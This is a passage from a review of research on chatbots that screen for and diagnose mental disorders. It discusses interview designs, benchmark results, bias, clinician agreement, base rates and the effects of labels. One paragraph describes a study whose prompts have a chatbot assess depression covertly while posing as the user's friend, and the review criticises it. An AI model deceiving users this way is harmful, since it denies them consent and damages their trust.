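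The bereaved woman has asked whether she is depressed, so she would probably accept a few questions to get an answer. But a user who only wants to talk about her father has not agreed to an assessment.

### Covering the ground without listening

People tend to disclose more in response to open questions than to closed ones, which they can answer in a word or two. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1987 study in which doctors interviewed actors playing patients. The doctors elicited only about 55 per cent of the information that experts considered important. Their use of open questions had a correlation of 0.72 with disclosure, compared with 0.37 for closed questions.

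In Shi and colleagues' pilot, six clinicians at Johns Hopkins University each interviewed one of two simulated patients by text for about 20 minutes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o conducted ten interviews with the same patients. GPT-4o recovered 88.0 per cent of the facts on a list of ten, and the clinicians recovered 38.9 per cent. The list covered background such as employment, family history and alcohol use, so the results are weak evidence of how well either would establish a symptom.

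GPT-4o was thorough, but every one of its messages contained a question, 26 or 29 in a row, while the clinicians sometimes just responded. When an interview had never touched on a topic, GPT-4o still gave a definite answer about it 56.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for the clinicians. It also established the details of a safety concern, such as suicidal thoughts, in only a third of its interviews, compared with two thirds for the clinicians. These numbers are small, but they fit a recognisable kind of bad interview, in which the interviewer covers every item on the list but misses the most important information.

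### How WiseMind divides the work

Wu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *WiseMind*, tried to solve the problem by giving the diagnostic reasoning and the wording to separate language-model agents. They took the idea from dialectical behaviour therapy, which distinguishes a "reasonable mind" from an "emotional mind". Each turn of the conversation goes like this:

1. A risk filter checks the user's message for dangerous content, such as talk of self-harm. It can send an alert or stop the conversation.
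2. The Reasonable Mind Agent looks up the current point in a graph of DSM-5 decision rules and retrieves the criterion stored there.
3. It compares the user's answer with the criterion and picks one of four actions: criterion met, criterion not met, more details needed, or contradiction with an earlier answer.
4. The chosen action determines the next point in the graph.
5. The Emotional Mind Agent receives that point and the action, checks the graph itself, and writes the next question in warm, non-judgemental language that reflects what the user has said.

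Both agents read from a shared memory of the conversation, the symptoms so far and any signs of risk. In the tests, they together took about 50 seconds per turn, a long wait for someone in distress.

The bereaved woman's "most days" is too vague to establish whether she meets the criterion for low mood, so the Reasonable Mind Agent should ask for more detail. The Emotional Mind Agent might then phrase the question as, "You said most days are low. Are there days when it lifts a little?" This is a question about frequency, but it wouldn't sound like one from a form.

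The order of the questions is harder to make gentle than their wording. Wu and colleagues adapted their graph from DSM-5-TR decision trees like those that Sarma and colleagues turned into yes-or-no questions. The tree for low mood covers drugs and medicines first, then physical illness, then depressive episodes. This order is sensible for diagnosis, but a woman who has just mentioned her father's death would soon face a question about her medication. The Emotional Mind Agent can phrase that question kindly, but the graph determines when it is asked.

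### What raised the empathy rating

Wu and colleagues report a diagnostic accuracy of 85.6 per cent and an empathy rating of 0.816 on a scale from 0 to 1. The empathy rating comes from 180 sessions in which six evaluators, with backgrounds in computing and human–computer interaction, played patients. Each evaluator received a scripted case, retold it in their own words and then rated the system.

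The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, which helps show where the empathy came from. Every version below except the last used GPT-4o throughout.

| Version | Empathy | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no manual | 0.417 | 31.6% |
| One agent with the graph | 0.513 | 70.7% |
| Two agents, no graph | 0.675 | 38.6% |
| Two agents with the graph | 0.692 | 80.2% |
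| The same, without "more details" | 0.398 | 55.5% |
| The same, without "contradiction" | 0.685 | 49.8% |
| Two agents with the graph, different models | 0.816 | 85.6% |

Splitting the roles raised the empathy rating from 0.513 to 0.692. The graph added almost nothing to this score, since the version with separate roles but no graph still reached 0.675. Wu and colleagues take the lower score as a sign that clinical structure makes replies more sensitive to context, but they give no margins of error for the empathy ratings, and a gap of 0.017 is too small to support that. The graph did raise the helpfulness rating from 0.602 to 0.701, and it more than doubled accuracy. Diagnostic criteria seem to have made this system more accurate with little effect on its empathy.

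The rest of the rise, from 0.692 to 0.816, came from using different models for the two agents, such as Mistral for the reasoning and Claude 3.5 for the wording. Claude 3.5 had already done well on empathy in a separate comparison, so some of this gain may come simply from using a better model for the wording.

The most useful result for a developer is that the system's score fell to 0.398 without the "more details" action, below that of a single agent with no manual. Without this action, the system has to treat a vague answer as a yes, a no or a contradiction and move on, much as a form does. Asking people what they meant improves the evidence, and they also seem to experience it as listening. At least in this one study, gathering better evidence did not conflict with showing empathy.

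### Patients made from the same rules

The accuracy figure is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract makes it seem. The abstract mentions it alongside 1,206 simulated conversations and 180 sessions with evaluators, but it comes from the simulations alone. It is the plain average of three rates: 87.5 per cent for depression, 93.3 for bipolar disorder and 76.0 for anxiety. The graph contains 24, 15 and 25 diagnoses in those groups, and the rates match 21 of 24, 14 of 15 and 19 of 25, which suggests that the figure is based on about 64 interviews. The reported margin of error of plus or minus nine points also fits a sample of that size, whereas 1,206 independent interviews would give about two. The version that performed best overall was less accurate for anxiety than a single agent with the graph, which reached 80 per cent.

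A deeper problem is that the evaluation was circular. To make most of the simulated patients, Wu and colleagues took a path through the DSM-5-TR decision trees, marked each criterion along it as met or not met, and had a language model write a few sentences of personal story for each criterion. WiseMind then questioned these patients by following a graph adapted from the same kind of tree, so every question on the right path had a prepared answer. Real people don't have prepared answers. A bereaved woman, for example, may not know whether her tiredness began before or after the funeral.

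The evaluators' sessions don't fill this gap, because the evaluators retold the same cases and none took part as a patient. Someone acting out depression can judge whether a reply sounds kind, but not how it feels to a patient who hasn't slept properly for three weeks. The researchers switched off the risk filter for the main comparisons and tested safety separately on 30 difficult cases. The system raised an alarm in all five cases that involved suicidal or homicidal talk. It did less well with simulated patients who barely answered, recovering in three cases out of five. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company developing the technology commercially.

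Wu and colleagues describe WiseMind as an assistant for clinicians and call for trials with real patients. Their results give decent support for separating the reasoning from the wording, but they are poor evidence that the system would diagnose real people correctly 85.6 per cent of the time.

### Working through a whole questionnaire

A simpler design gives the chatbot a published questionnaire and has it ask every item. *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (Ozgun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) does this with the DSM-5's general screening questionnaire, whose 23 items cover 13 areas, including low mood, sleep, psychosis and drug use. One agent rephrases each item as a natural question and tracks which ones the client has answered. A second agent plays the client. After the interview, a third retrieves passages from the DSM-5 and proposes a diagnosis with its reasons.

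The researchers generated 8,000 conversations, 2,000 with each of four models, and had a language model grade them. The models that scored highest for conversation quality were not the most accurate at diagnosis. Llama 4 and Mistral Saba scored between 4.26 and 4.41 out of 5 for conversation but diagnosed only 52 and 57 per cent of the clients correctly. QwQ, a reasoning model, scored between 3.64 and 4.23 for conversation and diagnosed 70 per cent correctly. This may be another reason to use different models for conversation and diagnosis, although the conversations involved no real people and no clinician graded them.

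The models did worst on adjustment disorder, a diagnosis for distress that follows a stressful event. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100 per cent is perfect, three of the four models scored below 3 per cent and the fourth, QwQ, scored 40 per cent. The models often classified the disorder as depression. Ozgun and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire lacks the detail about context and timing needed to distinguish the two. The bereaved woman could answer all 23 items, including the ones about hallucinations and drug use, and her answers might still not show when her symptoms began.

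HopeBot asks fewer questions and has a narrower aim. Guo, Lai and colleagues (*Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, 2026) built it on GPT-4o to give the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire by text or voice. It chats for up to 20 turns to build rapport, asks the nine items in order and then gives feedback. If someone gives a vague answer such as "maybe sometimes?", it offers the standard response options again. For scoring, the model only assigns each answer to one of the four options, and ordinary code adds up the total.

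In the study, 132 adults in the UK and China filled in the PHQ-9 themselves and then did it again with HopeBot. Agreement between the two scores was 0.92, where 1 is perfect, and the median difference was one point, but 37 people (28 per cent) moved into a neighbouring severity band. Participants took both tests in the same session, always in the same order, so they may have remembered their first answers. No clinician assessed them, so it is unclear which score was more accurate.

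Participants mostly liked the conversation, giving it 8.4 out of 10 for how comfortable they felt expressing their feelings without judgement. A third asked for help with an item, which a paper form cannot give. Of the 75 who compared the two results, 53 had more confidence in HopeBot's. Some who preferred their own result said that HopeBot's prompts had made them overthink. Others complained that when they disclosed something painful, HopeBot kept repeating that it was not a licensed psychologist. About 70 per cent of the participants had minimal or mild symptoms, so the ratings are less informative about people who are seriously depressed.

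HopeBot shows that a chatbot can give a questionnaire without annoying people or badly distorting the score. But it still has the limits of the PHQ-9, a nine-item screening test, and a pleasant conversation may make people trust the result more than they should.

### Interviews without a script

*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi et al., 2026) describes PsyCIDRA, a system that interviews people without a fixed list of questions. Its interviewing agent keeps private notes on the evidence so far, the topics it has covered, unresolved issues, possible diagnoses and the next one to three questions. The agent can also consult the ICD-11 and 60 short guides written by experts. The guide for guarded answers, for example, recommends asking shorter questions and respecting a refusal. After the interview, another agent reads the transcript and writes a report for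 a clinician, which the person interviewed never sees. The report can list up to three possible diagnoses, or none if there is too little evidence or the person doesn't seem to meet any criteria.

The researchers compared PsyCIDRA with the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, given simpler instructions. On 81 simulated patients not used in development, PsyCIDRA ranked the right diagnosis first in 60.5 per cent of cases, against 51.9 per cent for the simpler version. The researchers also analysed 101 interviews with volunteers recruited in Iran. Two psychologists read the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. PsyCIDRA agreed with the psychologists on whether to propose any diagnosis in 79.6 per cent of its interviews, and the simpler version did so in 65.4 per cent.

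The two systems interviewed different people, so a fairer comparison comes from having both versions of the diagnostic step read all 101 transcripts. The psychologists thought that 58 of these supported no diagnosis. PsyCIDRA's diagnostic agent gave no diagnosis for 39 of those 58, compared with 27 for the simpler version. This is an improvement, but PsyCIDRA's agent still proposed a disorder in the other 19. The psychologists worked from the transcripts alone, so if the interviewer didn't ask something important, they couldn't know the answer either.

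PsyCIDRA's interviews with these volunteers received higher ratings than the simpler version's for rapport and flow, but slightly lower ratings for diagnostic inquiry (3.53 against 3.68 out of 5). The psychologists also had concerns about how it handled a crisis in two of its 49 interviews. Since improving the conversation did not automatically improve the questions, there is good reason to measure the two separately.

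*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated only the model's questioning. Its 345 simulated patients, drawn from the MentalKG graph described earlier, reveal a fact only when a question targets it. After each answer, the study compared the model's list of possible disorders with those the evidence still allowed. It also measured whether each question helped distinguish between the remaining disorders, how long the interview took, and how much of the required evidence the model had collected by the end.

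Models with similar accuracy collected very different numbers of answers. Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed 75.9 per cent of the patients correctly after about 8 answers, and GPT-5.4 diagnosed 73.9 per cent correctly after about 15. GPT-5.4 collected the most evidence, but still only 73 per cent of what its own diagnoses required. Most models also ruled out alternatives too early. On average, Claude Sonnet 5's list of possible diagnoses contained only 59 per cent of the disorders that still fitted the evidence. A chatbot that settles on depression after the bereaved woman's first message may not ask about anything that would point to grief.

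DIPSY doesn't score empathy, and its design works against some empathic questions. If a question targets no clinical fact, the simulated patient expresses uncertainty or denies having the problem. "What was your father like?" would therefore count as a wasted turn, though a real mourner's answer might include much of what the chatbot needs to know. WiseMind's simulated patients similarly answer only what the system explicitly asks. Tuning a chatbot on patients like these could train it to ask closed questions.

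### The next two questions

Some developers include interviewing techniques in the chatbot's instructions. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect depression in simulated people through conversation. Its prompt instructs the interviewer to ask one question at a time, reflect back what it hears, limit replies to two to four sentences and never read out topics as a list. This is also good advice for a chatbot that talks to real people. The prompt also forbids any mention of depression, but only because the competition's rules do.

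*Breaking the Stigma! Unobtrusively Probe Symptoms in Depression Disorder Diagnosis Dialogue* (2025) goes further, with prompts that tell the chatbot to assess the person for depression while avoiding direct talk of it and pretending to be their friend. This might get more answers from people who are ashamed of their symptoms. But people can't refuse an assessment they don't know about, and someone who found out later would have good reason to distrust the next offer of help. The chatbot can explain why it is asking and still word its questions naturally.

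For the bereaved woman, the two most useful questions are when this began and whether she has thought of suicide.

| Criterion | As a checklist | As a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, and whether grief explains the symptoms | "On what date did your low mood begin?" | "Three weeks of waking at four, on top of losing your dad, sounds exhausting. You asked if you're depressed, and it would help to know when this started. How were you feeling and sleeping in the weeks before he died?" |
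| Recurrent thoughts of death or suicide | "In the past two weeks, have you had recurrent thoughts of death or suicide? Answer yes or no." | "Thank you for telling me. After a loss like this, some people have thoughts of ending their own life. Have you had any thoughts like that?" |

The question about timing comes first because the answer affects how to interpret all five of her symptoms, while a question about guilt could only add a sixth. In the conversational version, the question is open, so she can mention that she was already sleeping badly while her father was ill, or that she had changed her tablets that month. The checklist version would prompt her only for a date, which she might not remember.

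The question about suicide is closed in both versions because the chatbot needs a clear answer. Shi and colleagues designed their simulated patients to reveal thoughts of self-harm only when asked directly and carefully, in line with research on how people disclose them. She could easily deflect a gentle hint such as "Are you keeping safe?" The conversational wording makes it easier for her to say yes by mentioning that other mourners have had such thoughts.

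If she said yes, depression would be more likely under both manuals, but her safety would be more urgent than the diagnosis. The chatbot should then stop working through the criteria and find out whether she is in immediate danger.

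## Judging whether the evidence supports a diagnosis

Suppose the bereaved woman tells the chatbot that she slept well until her father died, takes no medicines and has had no thoughts of suicide. The chatbot has to judge whether her answers support a diagnosis, rule one out or leave the matter open. Language models do this well when the evidence is complete and much worse when it isn't. Clinicians have similar trouble, but a public chatbot has the further problem that most of its users won't have the disorder it is checking for.

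### Knowing the criteria and applying them

*MENTALBENCH*, the study that introduced the MentalKG graph, tested 22 models on 24,750 invented cases. Language models wrote the cases from the graph's rules, and each case came with four possible diagnoses. There were four types of case:

- 1,725 tidy clinical summaries with all the relevant facts
- 3,450 accounts in the patient's own words, with some facts missing
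- 6,525 first-person accounts that fit two disorders, because they leave out the fact that would separate them
- 13,050 similar accounts that include this fact, so that only one diagnosis is right

For the last two types, the prompt told the models to choose one or more answers, and a response counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right ones. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

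| Model | Tidy summary | Patient's own words | Two diagnoses possible | Only one possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 91 | 15 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 90 | 22 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 88 | 35 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 90 | 78 | 55 | 3 |

The paper's conclusion that performance collapses when patients speak for themselves is too strong. Models with more than 30 billion parameters lost under 4 points on average between the first column and the second, and smaller models lost about 11.

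Accuracy fell most sharply when two diagnoses were possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, 63 per cent, but it gave both diagnoses in only 15 per cent of these cases. The commercial models usually gave only one. Many open models made the opposite error, keeping a second diagnosis even when the account ruled it out. None of the 22 models got more than half right on both types of case.

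Part of each score therefore reflects how inclined a model is to give a single diagnosis. A model that always gave one diagnosis would score zero in the third column but could still do very well in the fourth. The overall score also favours models with this tendency, because more than half of the cases have a single right answer.

The difference between reciting a criterion and applying it is clearest with depression and bipolar disorder. If someone with depressive episodes also describes elevated mood, the graph's rule is to diagnose bipolar disorder if the manic symptoms meet the criteria for a full manic episode, and depression otherwise. A model can recite this rule perfectly, but to apply it, the model must also treat a remark like "I had an amazing few weeks in spring" as inconclusive and keep both diagnoses open.

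The researchers tested this by changing the instructions for cases with one right answer. The models all did well when told to choose only one diagnosis, but did poorly when told to choose one or more. So they could usually pick the best diagnosis, but were poor at judging how many diagnoses the evidence allowed. In a real conversation, nobody will tell them how many to choose. The models tested here date from 2025 or earlier, but the DIPSY study found that newer ones also rule out alternatives too early. Decision trees, which reduced overdiagnosis in Sarma and colleagues' tests, provide some of the rigour the models lack.

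The good scores on patients' own words are less reassuring than they look. The researchers deliberately left these accounts below the DSM's thresholds, yet the right answer was still a disorder, and the options did not include "no disorder" or "not enough information". If a chatbot named a disorder on such thin evidence, the label would be unsupported. The benchmark also could not include a case like the bereaved woman's, in which the main alternative to depression is ordinary grief.

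### When the patient's background tips the balance

When evidence is ambiguous, details unrelated to symptoms can also influence the diagnosis. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,152 short case descriptions. Half described clear anorexia nervosa, and half used vaguer wording that allowed other diagnoses. Each began with the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age group, income, command of English and the type of area they lived in. The researchers changed one of these details at a time and kept the clinical text the same. The models had to reply with a single diagnosis.

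In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed major depression in 25 per cent of White patients, 62 per cent of Black patients and 71 per cent of Latine patients. In these cases they diagnosed anorexia in 46 per cent of Asian patients, 25 per cent of White patients, 16 per cent of Black patients and 7 per cent of Latine patients. Income had a smaller effect. The models diagnosed depression in 46 per cent of poorer patients and 40 per cent of richer ones.

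The paper describes Black patients as over six times more likely than White patients to receive a depression diagnosis. This figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. The raw rate was two and a half times as high for Black patients, which is still a large difference given that only one word was changed.

However, the averages obscure an odd pattern that a simple racial stereotype would not produce. None of the 720 responses about White women gave a diagnosis of depression, although one of the ten models gave that diagnosis in 62 per cent of the ambiguous cases overall. Among men, Black patients had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than White patients.

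The vague texts also differ from one another. In the one that the paper prints in full, the person denies any preoccupation with food or weight, which makes depression a reasonable guess, while other quoted phrases mention concern about gaining weight. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, and they have published all the cases. Anyone relying on the exact percentages should first check how the different texts were distributed across the groups.

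The study is also limited because it covered only one disorder, left out the GPT-5 and Gemini families, and forced models to give a single answer when they might otherwise have hedged. Still, background made almost no difference once the evidence was complete, so developers who make chatbots ask for missing facts may protect users from bias as well as from ordinary mistakes.

### Borderline, narcissistic or healthy

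*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) used interviews of 50 to 70 minutes in which seven people in Poland told their life stories. Three had borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable emotions, relationships and self-image. Three had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves grandiosity and a need for admiration. The seventh was a healthy volunteer. Four experts had confirmed each patient's diagnosis.

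Sixteen models and model variants read each transcript three times. Six other clinicians, with an average of 18.5 years' experience, read each transcript once. Neither the models nor the clinicians received a list of possible diagnoses.

| | Models | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline cases found | 97.9% | 66.7% |
| Borderline diagnoses that were correct | 72.7% | 100% |
| Narcissistic cases found | 3.5% | 33.3% |

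The 3.5 per cent is 5 correct answers in 144 readings. All five came from two Gemini models, each of which recognised only one of the three narcissistic patients.

Even so, most of the models scored higher than the average clinician. Twelve of the 16 got 12 of their 21 readings right, or 57 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the clinicians. A model can get 12 right by recognising every borderline patient and the healthy volunteer while missing everyone with narcissistic personality disorder. With a different mix of patients, the clinicians would have scored higher.

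Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models avoid the word "narcissist" because it is an insult. Developers train models on human ratings that tend to reward agreeable replies, and calling a first-person speaker a narcissist is not agreeable. As support, they note that the models correctly judged the severity of the narcissistic patients' problems in 41 per cent of readings, against 22 per cent for the clinicians. The models may therefore have detected the problem without naming it.

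This idea is plausible but has little support. Severity had only four levels, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Drożdż and colleagues also mention that researchers have written far more about borderline personality disorder, which could make models more likely to give that diagnosis regardless of any associations they have with the other. The word "borderline" is itself not neutral. A direct test would retell the same stories in the third person, or ask the models to describe the pattern without naming it.

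The GPT models also leaned towards "healthy". GPT-4o gave this answer in 10 of its 18 readings of people who had a disorder, GPT-4.1 in 5, and the GPT-5 variants in 2 or 3 each. The researchers suspect that these models, too, were reluctant to use stigmatising words. A chatbot with this habit would give fewer false labels, but it could reassure someone who needs treatment. The habit wasn't general, however, and 54 of the 336 diagnoses across all the models were avoidant personality disorder, which none of the seven people had.

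The clinicians marked 19 per cent of their diagnoses as guesses, and some wrote that the text did not contain enough information. The models never chose "guessing" and never withheld a diagnosis for lack of evidence. No user was pressing them for an answer, so this overconfidence is separate from a model becoming more certain as the user does.

Seven cases can show very little about how often models make these errors. Repeated readings raise the number of diagnoses to 336 but don't add patients. A model that recognises half of all people with narcissistic personality disorder would still have a one in eight chance of missing three in a row. The study is good evidence that models can fail badly on particular people and that different models can share a blind spot, but it can't provide a detection rate for either disorder.

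### One symptom at a time

A wrong diagnosis may start with a wrong judgement about a single symptom. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, the study of three staged interviews, measured the accuracy of these judgements. GPT-5.1 ranked at the 64th percentile of the clinicians, whose accuracy averaged 68 per cent. These figures are for individual symptoms, not diagnoses, as idw's August 2026 press release, *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment*, makes clear.

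Individual clinicians' scores varied widely around the average, from 36 to 89 per cent on an interview. Pairs of clinicians who had watched the same recording disagreed on 35.5 per cent of the ratings. Pooling the clinicians' answers made them much more accurate. Their most common answer was wrong on 69 of the 300 items, while GPT-5.1 was wrong on 84. The model therefore did slightly better than a typical junior clinician but worse than a group of them.

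Of the clinicians' 69 errors, 44 were definite answers about symptoms that the expert panel had marked as impossible to assess from the interview. GPT-5.1 made 84 errors, and 33 were of this kind. In another 28, it marked a symptom as "not assessable" when the panel had judged it absent. A chatbot can recover from that mistake by asking another question, but it has no reason to ask if it wrongly decides that a symptom is present.

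Giving the ten models the official definition of each symptom did not improve their average accuracy, which went from 63 to 61 per cent, although the best two rose from 70 to 72. This fits the MentalBench results, where models also had more trouble weighing the evidence than with the rules themselves.

Some evidence never reaches a text chatbot. Working only from transcripts, GPT-5.1 marked 63 per cent of the ratings that depend on observation as "not assessable". One of the DSM's nine symptoms of depression is agitation or slowing that other people can observe. The bereaved woman can tell the chatbot that she feels slowed down, but it can't see whether she is.

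### How often clinicians agree

If two clinicians often disagree about the same patient, there is a limit to how well a chatbot can match either of them. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians separately see the same 100 patients, and each diagnoses depression in 30. If they chose at random, they would both say yes to about 9 patients and no to about 49, so they would agree on about 58. If they actually agree on 70, that is 12 more than chance out of a possible 42, which gives a kappa of 0.29.

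Two clinicians can agree about 70 patients out of 100 even though the second confirms only half of the first one's depression diagnoses. This happens if each diagnoses depression in 30 patients but only 15 patients receive the diagnosis from both.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) found poor agreement between clinicians diagnosing depression. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. For major depressive disorder, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.28 overall and ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four adult sites. It was 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, 0.54 for borderline personality disorder and 0.67 for PTSD. The trials had too few patients with narcissistic personality disorder to estimate kappa for it.

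This is disappointing, because the criteria were meant in large part to help psychiatrists agree. According to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, research about fifty years ago found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, and the DSM-III then introduced explicit criteria to make diagnoses more consistent.

The DSM-5 field trials graded kappa values of 0.20 to 0.39 as "questionable" and 0.40 to 0.59 as "good". Some psychiatrists thought these grades too generous. A letter to the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, available online as *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2018), cites a study of children's skin lesions that described its own kappa of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor".

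Clinicians disagree partly because many patients have several problems at once. One clinician may diagnose PTSD, depression, anxiety and an alcohol problem in a patient, while another who heard the same story attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. Patients may also say different things in different interviews.

The ICD-11 seems to do better. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* describes clinicians' agreement on depression in the field trials as substantial. But the two clinicians in those trials attended the same interview, as *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes, which makes agreement easier to reach.

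The DSM-5 figures suggest a practical limit on how often a chatbot can agree with a clinician. If the "correct" answer is one clinician's diagnosis, even a chatbot as good as a second clinician will often fail to match it. A developer who reports 90 per cent accuracy for depression is probably comparing the chatbot with a more clear-cut standard, such as a textbook answer or the rule that generated the case. A panel of experts with plenty of information can provide a better reference than a single clinician, but the six clinicians in the Polish study had only transcripts, and their kappa was 0.11.

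### Why most positive results can be wrong

Even a chatbot that judged symptoms well could be wrong about most of the people it flagged if few of its users had the condition (a low base rate).

Suppose the chatbot performs like the screening test described earlier. Its sensitivity is 85 per cent, and so is its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. For 2,000 users, the results would be:

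| Users with the condition | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 850 | 150 | 85% | 85% |
| 10% | 170 | 270 | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 85 | 285 | 23% | 99% |

The chatbot is equally accurate in all three rows. But in the last row, 1,900 people don't have the condition, and the chatbot wrongly flags 15 per cent of them, which produces 285 false positives compared with 85 correct positives. For even half of its positive results to be correct at this base rate, the chatbot would need a specificity of about 95.5 per cent.

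A specialist clinic may resemble the first row, because doctors refer people who seem likely to have the disorder. A chatbot open to the public is much closer to the last row. Users who ask whether they are depressed are probably more likely to be depressed than other users, so the rate among them may be higher than one in twenty, but a developer can't assume that it is one in two. Many recently bereaved users have the symptoms without the disorder, so the chatbot's specificity will probably be lower for them than for the public as a whole.

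False alarms also add up when a chatbot checks for many disorders, as it might when drawing on a whole diagnostic manual. If it ran ten independent checks, each with a specificity of 85 per cent, about 80 per cent of people with none of the ten disorders would still get at least one positive result. Real checks overlap and so aren't fully independent, which means the true figure would differ.

The Adult ADHD Self-Report Scale, for example, screens for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with six main questions, and four answers above a set threshold count as a positive result. Kraut, Ono and colleagues gave it to 595 patients at a family medicine clinic in Canada for *Does the format of the adult ADHD self-report scale influence screen-positive rates?* (2026). Thirty-two per cent screened positive, although only an estimated 2 to 7 per cent of adults have ADHD.

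Kraut and colleagues put the scale's positive predictive value at 12 to 22 per cent, so at least roughly four in five positive results would be false alarms. They took this range from two earlier papers rather than measuring it in their own clinic. One of these, *The Ability of Self-Report Methods to Accurately Diagnose Attention Deficit Hyperactivity* (Harrison and Edwards, 2023), reviewed ADHD screening questionnaires more widely. In clinical samples, the best positive predictive value was 61 per cent and most were below 20 per cent, but more than 96 per cent of negative results were correct. A chatbot that used such a questionnaire would therefore have much better grounds for doubting ADHD than for suggesting it.

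In *Screening for adult ADHD using brief rating tools*, Chamberlain, Cortese and Grant (2021) gave the same six questions to young adults in the general population. The scale flagged 26.0 per cent of 642 people in the UK and 17.3 per cent of 579 in the United States. They estimated that only about 11.5 per cent of the positive results were correct. Nobody interviewed the participants to check, so the estimate assumes that 2.5 per cent of them had ADHD. They also seem to have assumed that the scale caught all of these cases, so the estimate is too high if it missed any.

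The scale had looked far better when its developers first tested it, with a sensitivity of 68.7 per cent and a specificity of 99.5 per cent. At those rates, it should have flagged about 2 per cent of the young adults, but it flagged roughly ten times as many. A chatbot developer who applies a specificity figure from a validation study to the public could greatly underestimate how many users the chatbot will wrongly flag.

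## What a diagnostic label does to the person who receives it

If a public chatbot tells users when they seem to have a disorder, many of the users it tells won't have one. A wrong label does little harm if they ignore it, but it could do lasting harm if it changes how they see themselves. The effects of correct labels need checking too, since someone who has depression can still be worse off for being told so.

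### How a label might cause harm

In *Being Mentally Ill* (1966), the sociologist Thomas Scheff argued that many people behave oddly for a while and that this usually passes without anyone labelling it. But once someone is publicly labelled mentally ill, he claimed, others reward them for behaving as a mental patient is expected to and punish them for trying to stop, which makes the problem last. Critics replied that most people receive the label because they are already unwell, and that the treatment that follows often helps.

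Bruce Link and colleagues proposed a more modest version in 1989, called modified labelling theory, which doesn't claim that labels cause the original illness. People grow up learning that others distrust and look down on "mental patients", and after a diagnosis this belief applies to them. Someone who now expects rejection may hide the diagnosis or avoid company, which can lose them friends, work and self-respect, and make further illness more likely.

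In Scheff's account, a label affects a person only if others know about it and act on it, and a chatbot's label stays private unless the user tells someone. In Link's account, the person only has to believe the label, so a private conversation with a chatbot could be enough.

The psychologist Patrick Corrigan described how public prejudice turns into self-stigma. Someone knows a stereotype (that depressed people are weak, for example), agrees with it, applies it to themselves and loses self-esteem. They may then stop applying for jobs or seeing friends because they no longer see the point of trying. The process can stop at any stage, and Corrigan and Amy Watson noted in 2002 that some people respond to stigma with anger or indifference. If the bereaved woman regards depression as a common illness, the label is less likely to lower her self-esteem than if she grew up thinking of it as a weakness.

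The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people, unlike quarks and minerals, react to being classified. They learn what the classification implies about them and change to fit or resist it, and experts may then have to revise the classification. Hacking called this a looping effect. The best-known example is multiple personality. Early patients typically had two or three personalities, but as the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, many had more than a dozen. A chatbot could create a similar loop on a small scale. A user who has learned the criteria for ADHD from it may describe their next bad week in those terms, and the chatbot will then find that the description matches the diagnosis more closely.

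The newest of these ideas is the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews suggested in 2023 that mental health awareness campaigns are contributing to the rise in reported mental health problems. *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts* (Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. Some people recognise real symptoms that they had overlooked, which is what the campaigns are for. Others start to interpret milder distress as a disorder, and that belief may help cause the disorder. For example, someone who decides that their nerves are an anxiety disorder may stop going to parties and become more anxious about them.

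### What people gain from a diagnosis

Many people are glad to receive a diagnosis. *Experiencing mental health diagnosis* (Perkins, Ridler and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 67 studies from 13 countries, most of them based on interviews, with a total of 2,228 patients, clinicians and relatives. Patients found a diagnosis most helpful when it fitted their experience. It could bring relief, confirm that their suffering was real and help them make sense of it. Some blamed themselves less once they had a medical explanation, and some felt less alone after meeting people with the same diagnosis.

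The review also found many harms. Patients described hostility and exclusion, and some felt that others saw them as "just a diagnosis". A wrong diagnosis caused distress and led to unsuitable treatment. Being told that a condition was permanent or untreatable left people hopeless, and a diagnosis that led to no help left them frustrated and distrustful of services.

The effects also varied by disorder. Patients most often found a diagnosis of depression validating. Diagnoses of psychosis and personality disorder did the most damage to identity and hope, and people diagnosed with a personality disorder sometimes lost access to services as a result. A chatbot that wrongly suggests borderline personality disorder therefore probably does more harm than one that wrongly suggests depression, and a developer has good reason to require stronger evidence before a chatbot suggests it.

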